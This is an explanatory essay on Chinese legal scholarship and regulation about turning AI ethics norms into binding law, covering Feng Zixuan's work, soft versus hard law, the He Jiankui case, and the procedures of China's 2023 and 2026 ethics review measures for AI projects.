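# Feng Zixuan on turning AI ethics norms into binding law in China

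## Feng Zixuan's articles and the Chinese rules they address

Feng Zixuan (冯子轩) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the branch of law that governs what public authorities may order people to do and how courts check those orders. Chinese scholars in this and related fields have been studying how AI ethics norms should relate to law. These norms are published principles for developing and using AI, such as fairness or human control, that carry no penalty of their own. China has many, and since 2021 its authorities have created legal duties based on some of them. Whoever drafts the rules still has to decide which principles suit a legal duty, who checks a project against them, and what happens to an organisation that skips the check.

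### Feng's career and writings

A Zixuan Feng was a visitor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto from November 2016 to October 2017. According to the school's profile, she took a master's degree in constitutional and administrative law and then a doctorate at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing. She worked as an assistant judge on administrative cases at Chongqing's High People's Court in 2009–10, then returned to the university as a lecturer in 2011 and became an associate professor in 2013. The profile gives her name only in Latin letters, so she is probably 冯子轩, but this is not certain. She may well hold a different post by now.

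Her research at that time concerned government regulation, comparative administrative law and environmental policy, including the control of environmental risk. Feng held that better regulation is a key part of Chinese government reform and can bridge the gap between public policy and enacted law. Though she formed this view outside AI ethics, it is relevant there because AI ethics norms fall in that gap. Officials have announced what they want, but no statute yet requires anyone to do it. Her view is evidence of how she approaches regulation in general, but we can't infer from it which AI principles she would make binding.

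The only candidate for an article by Feng on AI itself is 生成式人工智能应用的伦理立场与治理之道：以ChatGPT为例 ("The ethical position and governance of generative AI applications: the case of ChatGPT"), in the *Journal of East China University of Political Science and Law*, 2024, no. 1, but this citation is unconfirmed. Judging by its title, the article is about what ethical stance to take towards generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) and how to govern its use. The title doesn't show what position Feng takes, so the detailed arguments about turning norms into duties have to come from other Chinese scholars and the official rules.

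### Soft law, hard law and the step between them

Soft law consists of rules that are meant to guide conduct but that the state does not enforce with sanctions, such as a notice asking train passengers to keep their phone calls short. The guidelines on humanoid robots that Shanghai released in 2024 are also soft law. Xinmin Weekly (2025) reported that they were issued as a text open for signature. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that create duties the state can enforce, such as a speed limit, for which police can fine speeding drivers.

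Shen Kui (沈岿, 2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *论软法的实施机制* ("On the mechanisms for implementing soft law") that soft law, which carries no sanctions, binds by persuasion. In Shen's view, people have a reason to follow a soft rule when it does not conflict with hard law and roughly fits what a community expects of the public good. The strength of that reason depends partly on the authority of the rule's makers and on how openly they consulted. Shen treats whether people actually comply as a separate question.

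On that second point, Shen argues that AI ethics norms have an "effectiveness deficit". The norms are abstract, they overlap and sometimes make one another less clear, and organisations have little motive to follow them voluntarily. There is also a fatalistic feeling that AI development will overrun any restraint. Shen would keep the norms anyway, because officials and companies can write soft rules quickly, try them out and apply them across borders. Shen favours supporting the norms indirectly, with hard law as one of several sources of support.

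Legalisation is the more direct remedy. It turns an ethical norm into a legal duty with a named duty-holder, a required act and a consequence for breach. Shanghai, for example, encouraged residents for years to sort their household rubbish, with mixed results. In July 2019 a municipal regulation required them to put each type of waste in the correct bin, and allowed officials to fine individuals who didn't up to 200 yuan (about 30 US dollars).

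Some Chinese scholars use a wider notion. *人工智能伦理的法律性质* ("The legal nature of AI ethics") borrows the term "juridification" (法化) from the sociology of law and finds three routes by which the ethics of science and technology has already entered the legal system:

- Thinkers who start from moral duties tend to argue for new rights, for example rights of personality, which in Chinese civil law protect such things as a person's name, likeness and privacy.
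- Those who judge rules by their results tend to favour soft law and new tools for government regulators.
- Those who start from good character look to the ethics of a community, such as a profession's code of conduct.

Only the first of these routes reliably leads to rules a court can enforce. A professional code may shape behaviour for decades without creating a legal duty, so a company learns little about its legal obligations from the fact that ethics has "entered the law" in this wide sense.

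Chinese officials have relied mostly on ethics review, in which a committee examines a research or development project and can approve it, require changes or reject it. For example, if a university psychologist wants to test a learning app on eight-year-olds, the committee might tell her to write a clearer consent form for the parents before she starts. The state can compel an organisation to hold a review, but according to Zhao Jingwu (赵精武, 2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* ("The systematic construction of the AI ethics review system"), the committee judges whether an innovation is reasonable by social norms that are not themselves compulsory. Zhao also warns that reviews in China often become a formality.

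### The gene-edited babies

China's push for legal control of research ethics owes much to a gene-editing experiment by He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter human cells, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. The risks to the girls were largely unknown, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection.

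In January 2019 investigators from Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had forged an ethics review document and evaded supervision, so some kind of ethics review had already been required. Guidelines that the science and health ministries issued in 2003 also forbade researchers to implant human embryos used in research, but they provided no penalty of their own.

Prosecutors had to use an existing crime that didn't fit the case very well, practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

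Legislators then closed the gap with two laws. The Civil Code, in force from January 2021, requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and not violate ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force from March 2021, made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in serious circumstances. The amendment is a full case of legalisation because it attached a prison term to an act that the old guideline had already forbidden.

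Liu, Xu and Shi (2024), in *He Jiankui's unprecedented offense and worrying comeback*, treat the scandal as the trigger for China's legal reforms of science ethics, but they find the underlying causes in social development, public concern and the determination of policymakers. The timetable for AI supports their view. The State Council, China's central government, issued a national plan for AI in July 2017, more than a year before the twins' birth became public. According to *China's normative systems for responsible AI*, a chapter on the country's mix of soft and hard law, the plan called for initial ethical norms by 2020, initial AI laws and regulations by 2025 and a more complete system of both by 2030. Officials therefore already planned to legislate on AI before the scandal showed them that a guideline without a penalty, backed by a review that nobody verified, could fail completely.

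Liu and colleagues also see a drawback in the speed of the response. Ministries wrote rules separately, and the results were fragmented and in places contradictory. They want China to merge these rules and raise their legal rank. In Chinese law, statutes from the national legislature rank highest, followed by State Council regulations, formal ministry rules, and then ordinary ministry documents.

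Another reason to be careful with the precedent is that biomedical ethics had a fairly definite act to prohibit, implanting an edited embryo. An AI developer, by contrast, may retrain a model every few weeks and sell it for uses nobody had in mind at the start. *人工智能伦理的法律性质* compares the two fields and concludes that legal rules for AI ethics must meet three conditions. Engineers must be able to build the moral rule into the technology, the rule must fit the particular setting of use more closely than in medicine, and it must work through procedures tied to the technical process. On this view, legislators can adopt medicine's review committees but would be unwise to adopt all of its rules.

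### From guidance to compulsory review

Five official documents mark the path from AI ethics norms towards binding rules.

- **September 2021:** A government-appointed expert committee published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the 2021 Ethical Norms), non-binding guidance for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.
- **December 2021:** The national legislature's Standing Committee revised the Science and Technology Progress Law, which from 1 January 2022 obliged research institutes, universities and companies to set up ethics review for their scientific work.
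- **March 2022:** The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Opinions on strengthening ethics governance in science and technology (the 2022 Opinions), which named AI alongside the life sciences and medicine as a field where organisations doing ethically sensitive research should have a review committee.
- **September 2023:** The science ministry and nine other bodies issued the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) (the 2023 Measures), which laid down a common review procedure from 1 December 2023.
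- **April 2026:** Chinese authorities released trial measures on ethics review and services for AI (the 2026 AI Measures), which adapt that procedure to AI.

Only the second of these is a statute. The 2022 Opinions are a policy statement from the top of the party and the government. Officials take such statements very seriously, but they are not legislation. The 2023 Measures have ten issuers but are still an ordinary ministry document, which limits the penalties they can create.

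The list also shows that the main requirement Chinese authorities have written into law so far is the duty to hold a review. The principles serve as criteria for that review. Xinmin Weekly lists those in the 2023 Measures as promoting human well-being, respecting the right to life, fairness and justice, reasonable control of risk, and openness. If a hiring algorithm is subject to review, the company has a definite duty to submit it, but the committee decides whether the algorithm is fair, and a different committee might decide otherwise.

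"Ethics" also covers more in these rules than an English-speaking reader might expect. In August 2025, the industry ministry and other bodies, including the office that runs China's internet regulator, released a draft of the AI measures for public comment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation titled *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to the translators' introduction, the committees are meant to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. This is the translators' interpretation, not the draft's own wording, but it suggests that the Chinese debate is about more than bias and privacy.

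If Feng's ChatGPT article did appear in the first issue of 2024, it came out after the first four documents and more than two years before the 2026 AI Measures. Law journals take months to publish an article, so she probably wrote most of it while the 2023 Measures were still a draft or had only just come out. China's interim measures on generative AI services, binding since August 2023, also dealt directly with her subject. They required providers, in general terms, to respect social morality and ethics, but did not create an ethics review for AI. An article written then could discuss general ethics review as a recent development, but an AI-specific review system only as a proposal.

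According to a Fudan University report on AI ethics worldwide, the subject is moving towards law, institutions and engineering, and away from its older academic concern with freedom. China still has no general AI statute. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, no official draft has come out. Scholars have written their own drafts, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk AI activities.

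## Which ethical norms should become legal duties

China's lawmakers will soon have to choose which ethical norms to turn into legal duties. *中国人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, notes that China has committed to researching AI legislation further and then drafting it. The essay warns against building a statute around a list of feared risks, because AI systems differ so much in ability and use. Working from a list of ethical principles would raise a similar problem, since some of the principles in the 2021 Ethical Norms would make workable law and others would make bad law.

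### What goes wrong when the norms are voluntary

The case for legalisation starts from evidence that voluntary norms change little, and Shen collects much of that evidence. By 2020, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch had catalogued more than 160 AI ethics guidelines from around the world, only ten of which had any enforcement mechanism. The count does not show whether this affected anyone's behaviour.

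An experiment at North Carolina State University came closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each with a multiple-choice ethical decision. They told one group to use the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and did not show the code to the other. The difference between the two groups' answers was not statistically significant. This is decent evidence that giving people a code does little. But the participants had no manager, budget or deadline, and a company that builds its norms into its pre-launch product checks might get a different result.

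Shen also describes two obstacles that better drafting wouldn't remove. One is a "compliance paradox": developers may need large amounts of data to build a system that protects privacy, and may have invaded people's privacy to collect it. Shen concedes that nobody has shown how common this is. The other comes from sociology, where the German scholar Ulrich Beck compared ethics in modern society to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. Markets, companies and laboratories each pursue their own goals, so ethical criticism from outside has little influence on their decisions.

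*算法科技伦理法制化的逻辑证成与建构进路* ("The case for legalising algorithm ethics and how to do it") argues that the law should enforce written ethical norms for algorithms, because their goals are clear but nobody has to comply with them.

That seems to me only half of the trouble.

Attaching a fine to a vague norm leaves it vague and means a company can be punished for guessing wrong about what it requires. Norms can also succeed without legal force when they are specific enough. A team led by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru designed "datasheets" on which the makers of a training dataset record where the data came from, how they processed it and its intended use. Shen reports that Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying the datasheets internally, though no law required them to.

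### The argument for waiting

Zhi Zhenfeng and Liu Jiakun take the opposite view in *伦理先行* ("Ethics first", 2024). They argue that national legislation would be premature because existing Chinese law already sets minimum safety requirements for generative AI, nobody can tell where the technology or the industry is heading, and some of the alleged security risks may be manufactured anxiety. They propose that engineers, companies, the public and regulators work out shared norms through practice, and that those norms become law once there is enough experience and agreement.

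The main question is whether practice will produce that agreement. Shen cites a survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 documents containing AI ethics norms. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document, and substantive disagreement about the meaning of all eleven. People evidently agree quite quickly on words such as "fairness", but they may never agree on what the words require unless someone with authority picks a meaning. Zhi and Liu's approach delays that decision. Their worry about picking too early is still serious, because a legislature that chooses the wrong meaning may take years to correct it.

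Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui argue for combining hard and soft law in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI", 2024). They say that AI risks spread too fast and change too unpredictably for hard law to manage alone, but that soft law often lacks authority and nobody supervises how organisations carry it out. They propose hard law to support the soft rules, along with better drafting, a standard procedure for making soft rules and a mechanism for putting them into effect. *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* ("Soft-law governance of AI: international practice and reflections for China", 2026) likewise recommends a "dynamic match" between hard and soft law.

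These points are hard to object to, but a drafter still needs to know which norms should become legal duties. Feng's idea of regulation as a bridge between policy and enacted law would fit either position, because Zhi and Liu also expect some norms to become law eventually.

### Sorting the six principles

*人工智能伦理的法律性质* offers the most usable test. The table applies the test's three conditions (buildable, specific to a setting, procedural) to the six basic principles of the 2021 Ethical Norms. The last column is an assessment, not an official classification.

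| Basic principle | Most definite part of the text | Suitable as a legal duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve human well-being | Put the public interest first | No |
| Promote fairness and justice | Offer alternatives to vulnerable groups where needed | In part |
| Protect privacy and security | Respect informed consent and handle personal data lawfully | Yes, and largely law already |
| Ensure AI is controllable and trustworthy | Let people decline, leave or stop an AI system | Yes, setting by setting |
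| Strengthen responsibility | Treat humans as ultimately responsible | Only once a rule names who |
| Improve ethical literacy | Learn and spread knowledge of AI ethics | No |

Privacy is the easiest case because the norms on it are already mostly law. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, about five weeks before the expert committee published the norms. The norms repeat the statute's requirement that organisations handle personal information lawfully, legitimately, only as necessary and in good faith.

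Human control also does well on the test, because engineers can build an off switch and inspectors can check that it works. Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms to offer users either recommendations that ignore their personal traits or an easy way to turn recommendations off. But a general right to stop any AI system at any moment would be a mistake. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi should be able to make it pull over, but not to cut its power in the fast lane of a motorway.

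Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, would also give priority to human control. In an essay that Caixin (2025) published in Chinese translation, he argues that people often exaggerate the need for new AI rules, and that the new general rules that are needed mainly concern human control and transparency. For the public sector, he thinks limiting officials' power to hand decisions to an AI system matters more than restricting how the system behaves. Such a limit is convenient for drafters because the duty falls on an identifiable official.

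Fairness is much harder to turn into a legal duty. Suppose 60 per cent of a bank's applicants from one city would repay a loan, against 40 per cent from another. If the bank could predict repayment perfectly and lent to exactly those who would repay, its approval rates would also be 60 and 40 per cent. It could equalise the rates only by refusing people who would repay or lending to people who wouldn't. Either policy might count as fair, so a bank with a duty to "be fair" would have to guess which one the regulator meant.

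Narrower duties avoid the problem. A rule could require a hospital with an AI booking system to keep a staffed telephone line for elderly patients who can't use it. The Personal Information Protection Law already forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. "Unreasonably" leaves some room for argument, but an inspector can at least compare what two customers paid for the same hotel room.

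The norms on well-being and ethical literacy should stay non-binding. A legislature could require developers to take ten hours of ethics training a year, but an inspector would then be checking attendance rather than whether people can recognise an ethical problem, which is the aim of the literacy norm.

### The legal route, and support for the norms that stay soft

Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen propose that the law start with procedure. In *科技治理的伦理之维及其法治化路径* ("The ethical dimension of science and technology governance and its legalisation", 2022), they argue for moderate legal intervention, in which an orderly process of ethical reflection, such as ethics review, produces guidance with some binding force. In *科技治理"伦理化"的法律意涵* ("The legal meaning of the ethical turn in technology governance"), Zhao Peng proposes different regulation for each stage. Researchers and designers would face broad principles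 and procedural requirements, while regulators would respond more directly to how people use the finished technology.

Wang Shao also takes a different approach to each stage in *人工智能伦理治理与人工智能法治的对齐* ("Aligning AI ethics governance with the rule of law for AI"). Wang wants to tolerate errors at the design stage, combine ethics and law in supervision, and impose proportionate liability once something has gone wrong.

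It makes sense to put the more exact duties on users, because a developer may not know whether a customer will use its model to sort photographs or to assess loans, while a bank knows how it uses the model. But some faults start with the developer. A bank can't explain a model's decision if the company that built the model kept no usable records, so a duty on the bank to explain decisions needs at least a duty on the developer to keep records.

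A case from Arkansas suggests that procedural duties can have real force. Shen mentions an algorithm there that sharply cut the care available to some people with diabetes or cerebral palsy, as an example of how varied AI's ethical problems are. Patients sued, and the state's courts blocked the system without having to define fair care, because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change.

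For the norms that stay soft, Shen names six mechanisms that can give them effect:

- organisations that keep promoting the norms and watching how companies apply them;
- pressure from the press, employees and outside monitors;
- rewards, such as certification, government purchasing and lighter regulation;
- technical methods that help engineers design with ethics in mind;
- specific benchmarks for particular products, since a robot that bathes patients raises different concerns from one that helps them walk;
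- links between soft law and hard law.

The second of these probably transfers least well to China. Shen's examples of pressure come from the United States, where Google employees protested against a military contract and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Shen adds that public criticism works only where debate is open and consumers care about ethics and can switch to a better product. Chinese workers can't form independent unions, and the state controls the press. Government purchasing looks more promising, because a city that buys AI systems can refuse those without a certificate.

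Hard law can support an ethical norm without making the norm itself a legal duty. In the United States, as Shen explains, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise about AI ethics as an unfair or deceptive practice. The company chose its own norm, and the law requires only that it not mislead people about it. Shen's other American example, the 2017 Asilomar AI principles, is weaker. Shen describes them as having entered California's legislation, but the state's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution that created no duties.

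### Transparency written as a duty

Transparency is not one of the six basic principles, but the 2021 Ethical Norms' more detailed guidance for developers includes making algorithms more transparent and explainable and, gradually, open to audit. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures also names the principle but doesn't specify who must disclose what, or to whom. In the survey of 84 documents, transparency was the most common principle, but the documents differed on what to disclose, why, in which fields and by what means.

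Suppose a drafter wants to apply the principle to banks that use AI to decide on consumer loans. The rule might read:

> If a lender refuses a consumer loan by automated decision, it must within ten working days give the applicant the main reasons in writing and offer a fresh decision by a member of staff. For three years, the lender must keep the applicant's data, the model version and the reasons. If it cannot produce this record, the regulator must presume that it gave no reasons. The regulator may order the lender to correct a breach and may fine the lender.

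The duty falls on the lender, since it deals with the applicant and chose to use the model. The lender must send a letter with reasons and an offer. The deadline makes it easy to see when the lender has failed to do so, and the record provides the proof. A lender that breaches the duty faces a correction order or a fine, while the fresh decision gives the applicant a remedy that a fine would not.

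Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law already covers part of this rule. It lets a person demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their interests, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. It doesn't set a deadline for the explanation or specify what it must contain. The draft rule would do both for one kind of decision, and the applicant would not have to request the explanation.

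For example, if a bank refused a man's application because its data still showed a debt he had repaid, he would learn about the mistake and could have it corrected. An inspector could pull 200 refusals from the files and check whether each has a letter, without understanding how the model works.

Some of the losses come from the technology. A modern model may combine hundreds of inputs, and different methods of estimating which ones mattered most can give different answers for the same applicant, so a bank might send reasons that are plausible but wrong. Banks may also give stock reasons. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and the official sample form includes a checklist with entries such as insufficient income. Applicants still learn more from a ticked box than from a refusal with no reasons.

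The duty's wording also leaves out cases that the general principle covers. It applies only to refusals, so a bank could approve a doubtful applicant at a ruinous interest rate without explaining anything. The drafter could extend the rule to expensive loans, but would then have to define "expensive", and lenders would set rates just below the threshold. The general principle has no such threshold, which helps a conscientious bank decide how to behave but makes it harder for a regulator to punish a careless one.

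The rule also covers only what one applicant can learn about one decision. Researchers could not use it to find out what data the developer used, or whether a bank refuses people from one district twice as often as equally creditworthy people from another. For problems like that, Chesterman, in an essay in Caixin, points to impact assessments and audits, which would let someone outside the bank examine the refusals together.

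## How an ethics committee would review an AI project

Under the 2023 Measures, an organisation must submit an ethically risky research project to an ethics committee, usually its own, and wait for approval. The 2026 AI Measures keep most of this procedure and add questions specific to AI. No confirmed writing by Feng discusses how such committees should work.

### Who needs a committee and who sits on it

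Article 4 of the 2023 Measures makes universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. Those in fields such as the life sciences, medicine and AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves an "ethically sensitive" area. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) pointed out in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may have to set up their own ethics committees") that the Measures don't define these areas, although the definition determines which companies must set up a committee.

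The August 2025 draft of the AI rules used a different test. In CSET's translation, it required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, which sounds like a test of money and staff. That might have covered a large company with harmless products but not a start-up with a dangerous one. The final text drops that test and refers back to Article 4, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Sensitivity is a better test than resources, but the change also brings back the undefined phrase.

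Under Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, a committee needs at least seven members. They must include scientists from the relevant field, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, both men and women, and someone from outside the organisation. For AI projects, the 2026 AI Measures call for expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

The organisation must give its committee staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to keep it independent. The rules don't specify those measures, and the organisation still picks the members. A meeting needs five members, and approval takes two-thirds of those present, so four votes can be enough. Four employees could therefore approve their employer's project even if the only outsider present votes against it.

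Medical research committees follow a stricter rule that requires the votes of more than half of their whole membership, as Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) explain in *《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的解读与实施思考* ("Interpreting and implementing the Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review"). Zhou, Sun and Zhou see the looser rule as a concession to new and small committees outside medicine. On a committee of seven, the minimum is four votes under either rule, but on a committee of 21 it is eleven under the medical rule and four under the looser one.

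### Outsourced review and support services

An organisation without a suitable committee still has to get its risky projects reviewed. The 2023 Measures let it commission another organisation's committee in writing, and researchers with no employer can do the same. The 2026 AI Measures add specialised service centres, which provincial authorities and national ministries can set up within existing organisations. A centre must have qualified full-time staff, and officials supervise it.

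This should help small companies most. A start-up with twelve employees can't easily find seven suitable committee members or give them enough work. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues proposed regional committees, organised by the provinces, for research institutes with the same difficulty. The service centres came later and resemble that proposal, though this doesn't show that the drafters took the idea from it.

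The centres can also sell training and advice. The 2026 AI Measures provide for support through risk monitoring, testing, certification and consulting, with extra help for small companies. They also encourage organisations to share good datasets for ethics review and to develop auditing tools. Most of these provisions are only encouragement, and a company that receives no help has no obvious legal claim against anyone.

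A centre that both advises companies and reviews their projects has a conflict of interest, which the drafters only partly addressed. The final text, unlike the draft, bars a centre from doing both the first review and the expert re-review of the same project. But it doesn't bar a centre from advising a company on its application and then reviewing that application. Accountants have had similar trouble auditing companies that also paid them for consulting.

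### From application to decision

The 2023 Measures apply to research on people, including research that uses their personal data, and to research on animals. They also cover other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The 2026 AI Measures cover AI research and development that may pose similar risks, and they add risks to human dignity. A possible risk is enough for a project to be covered, but the project leader is the first to judge whether there is one.

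The project leader then submits a project plan, an assessment of the ethical risks and a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The project plan covers the funding, the staff, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, how the team will test the system and who will use it. The risk assessment includes measures to prevent the risks and a plan for emergencies.

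Assessing risk is the hard part of the review because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, organisations have few methods for measuring ethical risk. They suggest the drug regulator's guidance on weighing the benefits and risks of new medicines as one model. That guidance is of limited use here, because researchers can count side effects in a drug trial but have no agreed way to measure a loss of dignity.

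The drafters also seem to have narrowed the assessment. In the 2025 draft, applicants were to consider the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology, but the final text, in the Geopolitechs translation, mentions only its expected application. For example, a voice-cloning tool may be intended for patients who are losing their speech, but fraudsters could use it to imitate someone's daughter on the phone. A competent committee would ask about fraud anyway, but the applicant has a weaker duty to raise it.

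Once the committee or service centre accepts the application, it chooses a procedure. Two members can review a project under the simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. They can also use this procedure for small changes to an approved plan that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit, and for follow-up checks where little has changed. If either reviewer objects or has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting.

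The reviewers have 30 calendar days from acceptance to approve the project, approve it after changes or reject it. They can extend the deadline for complex cases or missing documents, and the rules set no maximum extension. If they reject the project or want changes, they must give reasons or suggestions.

The draft's middle option was to review the project again after the company revised it. "Approval after modification" is quicker, but it doesn't clearly require the committee to meet again and check that the company made the changes.

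An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are good, the reviewers must make a new decision within seven working days. The appeal goes to the same body that made the first decision, so it is more useful for correcting a misunderstanding than for challenging a biased committee.

### What the reviewers must examine

The 2023 Measures already required algorithms to be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, but in general terms. Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures turns these ideas into six groups of questions:

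- **Human well-being:** Does the project have scientific and social value, and are its risks reasonable given its benefits?
- **Fairness:** Did the developers choose training data by sensible standards, and have they acted to prevent bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithm?
- **Control:** Can the system cope with extreme conditions and interference, can users step in, and are there plans for monitoring and emergencies?
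- **Transparency:** Do the developers reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and use technical methods to make it easier to explain?
- **Accountability:** Do logs record enough about the data, algorithms and models at each stage, and do the staff have the right qualifications?
- **Privacy:** Do the developers protect private data when they collect, store, process and use it?

The draft had five groups. The last included both social value and staff qualifications, and privacy had no group of its own. The draft also stated that the logs should make it possible to identify who was responsible when something went wrong. The final wording includes traceability but omits this aim, which makes it slightly less useful for establishing fault.

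A reviewer can check some of these points fairly directly, by reading the logs or asking an engineer to show how a user overrides the system. Well-being is too vague to be a legal duty but works better as a question that a committee must discuss. The vagueness is a problem again when the committee rejects a project for having too little social value, because the applicant has no fixed standard to argue from.

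### Follow-up, emergencies and expert re-review

After approval, the project leader must promptly report any change in the ethical risks. The reviewers must normally check the project at least every 12 months, and they can suspend or stop it. A year is a long time in AI development, so the reviewers rely heavily on the project leader to report changes honestly between checks.

In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the reviewers should normally finish within 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-review, the work before that should take no more than 36 hours. Outside experts still check the project, but they have very little time to learn how an unfamiliar system works.

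Expert re-review is for projects on an official list. The 2023 list has seven entries, four of them in biology and medicine, such as work on brain implants for treating neurological disease. The other three concern AI, and the 2026 AI Measures repeat them with slightly different wording:

- systems that join humans and machines and significantly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, apps and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
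- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The organisation's own committee or a service centre reviews the project first. If it approves, the organisation applies for re-review to the provincial authorities, or to a national ministry if it is a centrally controlled state company. Under the 2023 Measures, the re-review panel has at least five experts and can't include members of the original committee. The experts examine whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and the organisation should receive their answer within 30 days. The committee or centre then makes the final decision based on their answer.

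Zhou and colleagues welcome this as a move away from letting organisations judge themselves. They also expect panels to apply uneven standards at first because they lack experience, so one might approve a project that another would reject. Their own provincial example is Sichuan, whose science department asked institutions to nominate experts with senior titles or doctorates for a shared pool. This makes reviewers easier to find but won't ensure that they apply the same standards.

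### Zhao Jingwu's objection

Zhao Jingwu complains that reviews become a formality. The abstract of Zhao's 2025 article traces the problem to the lack of a settled purpose for AI ethics review, which leaves its scope, criteria and procedure vague. Zhao has a point, because how a review should work depends on what it is for. A review meant to prevent accidents should resemble a safety test, with engineers and a pass mark, but a pass mark is little help in catching uses that humiliate people even when the system works perfectly.

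Zhao treats review as a test of reasonableness and wants reviewers to identify early any uses that might harm personal dignity. Regulators would then consider the result alongside a safety assessment when deciding what to do. Zhao would also separate general ethics committees from ethics *review* committees, which the 2023 Measures combine by putting "review" in brackets in the committee's name. Only organisations working in sensitive fields would have to set up a review committee.

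Article 4 had limited the duty to sensitive areas since December 2023, more than a year before Zhao's article made that last proposal. Zhao does begin to supply the missing definition of "sensitive" by naming three situations that call for review: new ways of applying AI, projects with unusually serious ethical risks, and work by "gatekeeper" technology companies. Officials could list the gatekeepers quite easily, but people would argue over "unusually serious" just as they would over "sensitive".

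The best reply to Zhao is that a committee can be useful before anyone agrees on its exact purpose. A commentary in Xinmin Evening News (2025) on the draft AI rules describes committees that guide staff through risk assessments, follow projects from start to finish and train people. An engineer who has to tell a lawyer in the first month where the training data came from may fix a problem that would never have reached a court. This continuing attention is also one of Shen's mechanisms for soft law, and it fits the procedural condition in *人工智能伦理的法律性质*.

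Committees might also develop clearer criteria as they review projects. Zhi and Liu expect shared norms to come out of practice, and a few thousand reviews would provide a lot of it. None of these writers was replying to Zhao, but together they make a decent case for starting with an imperfect system.

The reply is much more convincing when a committee gives advice than when it refuses a project. If a committee can stop a company's project, the company deserves to know the standard in advance. Committees also can't learn much from one another unless they publish their decisions, which the 2026 AI Measures don't require. So Zhao seems right about the criteria, even with the six groups of questions. Requiring fewer companies to have committees wouldn't solve that problem, because a company without one would send its risky projects to a service centre that asks the same questions.

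### A model that can sway public opinion

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province, wants to build a model that writes scripts for short videos and predicts which version will persuade which viewers. It plans to sell the model to charities that need blood donors and to shops that want customers. The company has its own seven-member ethics committee.

The project belongs on the list for expert re-review. The relevant entry covers what a system can do, so a worthy purpose like blood donation doesn't exempt it. The company would have a weak argument if it said that its model only writes scripts and has no audience of its own, because the product is sold on its ability to choose the script that will move people. A general chatbot would be a harder case, since it can also write propaganda if asked, and the list gives no minimum number of users or measure of influence.

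The company submits its plan, risk assessment and written promise. The committee accepts them on 1 March 2027 and has until 31 March to decide. The company wants to train the model on 40 million comments from video platforms, so the members ask whether it may lawfully use them and how it will remove names. They ask whether the model targets lonely or elderly viewers because those viewers are easier to persuade. They also ask whether viewers will know that a machine wrote the script, and whether a customer can stop a campaign once it has started to spread.

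Five members attend, and four vote to approve the project after changes. The company must remove age targeting, log every campaign and check who its customers are. The customer check matters most, because the obvious danger is that a customer will use the system to start a panic about a bank rather than to find blood donors. The final wording on risk assessment did not clearly require the company to raise that danger itself.

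The company makes the changes and applies for re-review on 5 April. Because it is private, it applies to the Zhejiang authorities, whose experts have until 5 May to respond. If the experts find that the committee never properly considered political or financial manipulation, the committee must take that into account in its final decision. Without extensions, the two reviews take up to 60 days, plus any time the company needs between them.

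Article 26 may exempt a project from expert re-review if it already falls under registration, filing or approval rules for areas such as generative AI, and those rules include compliance with ethical requirements. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. If the company offers its model to the public, it can argue that these checks make re-review unnecessary. The exemption could then remove many of the best-known products from the re-review list, even though the list seems intended to cover them.

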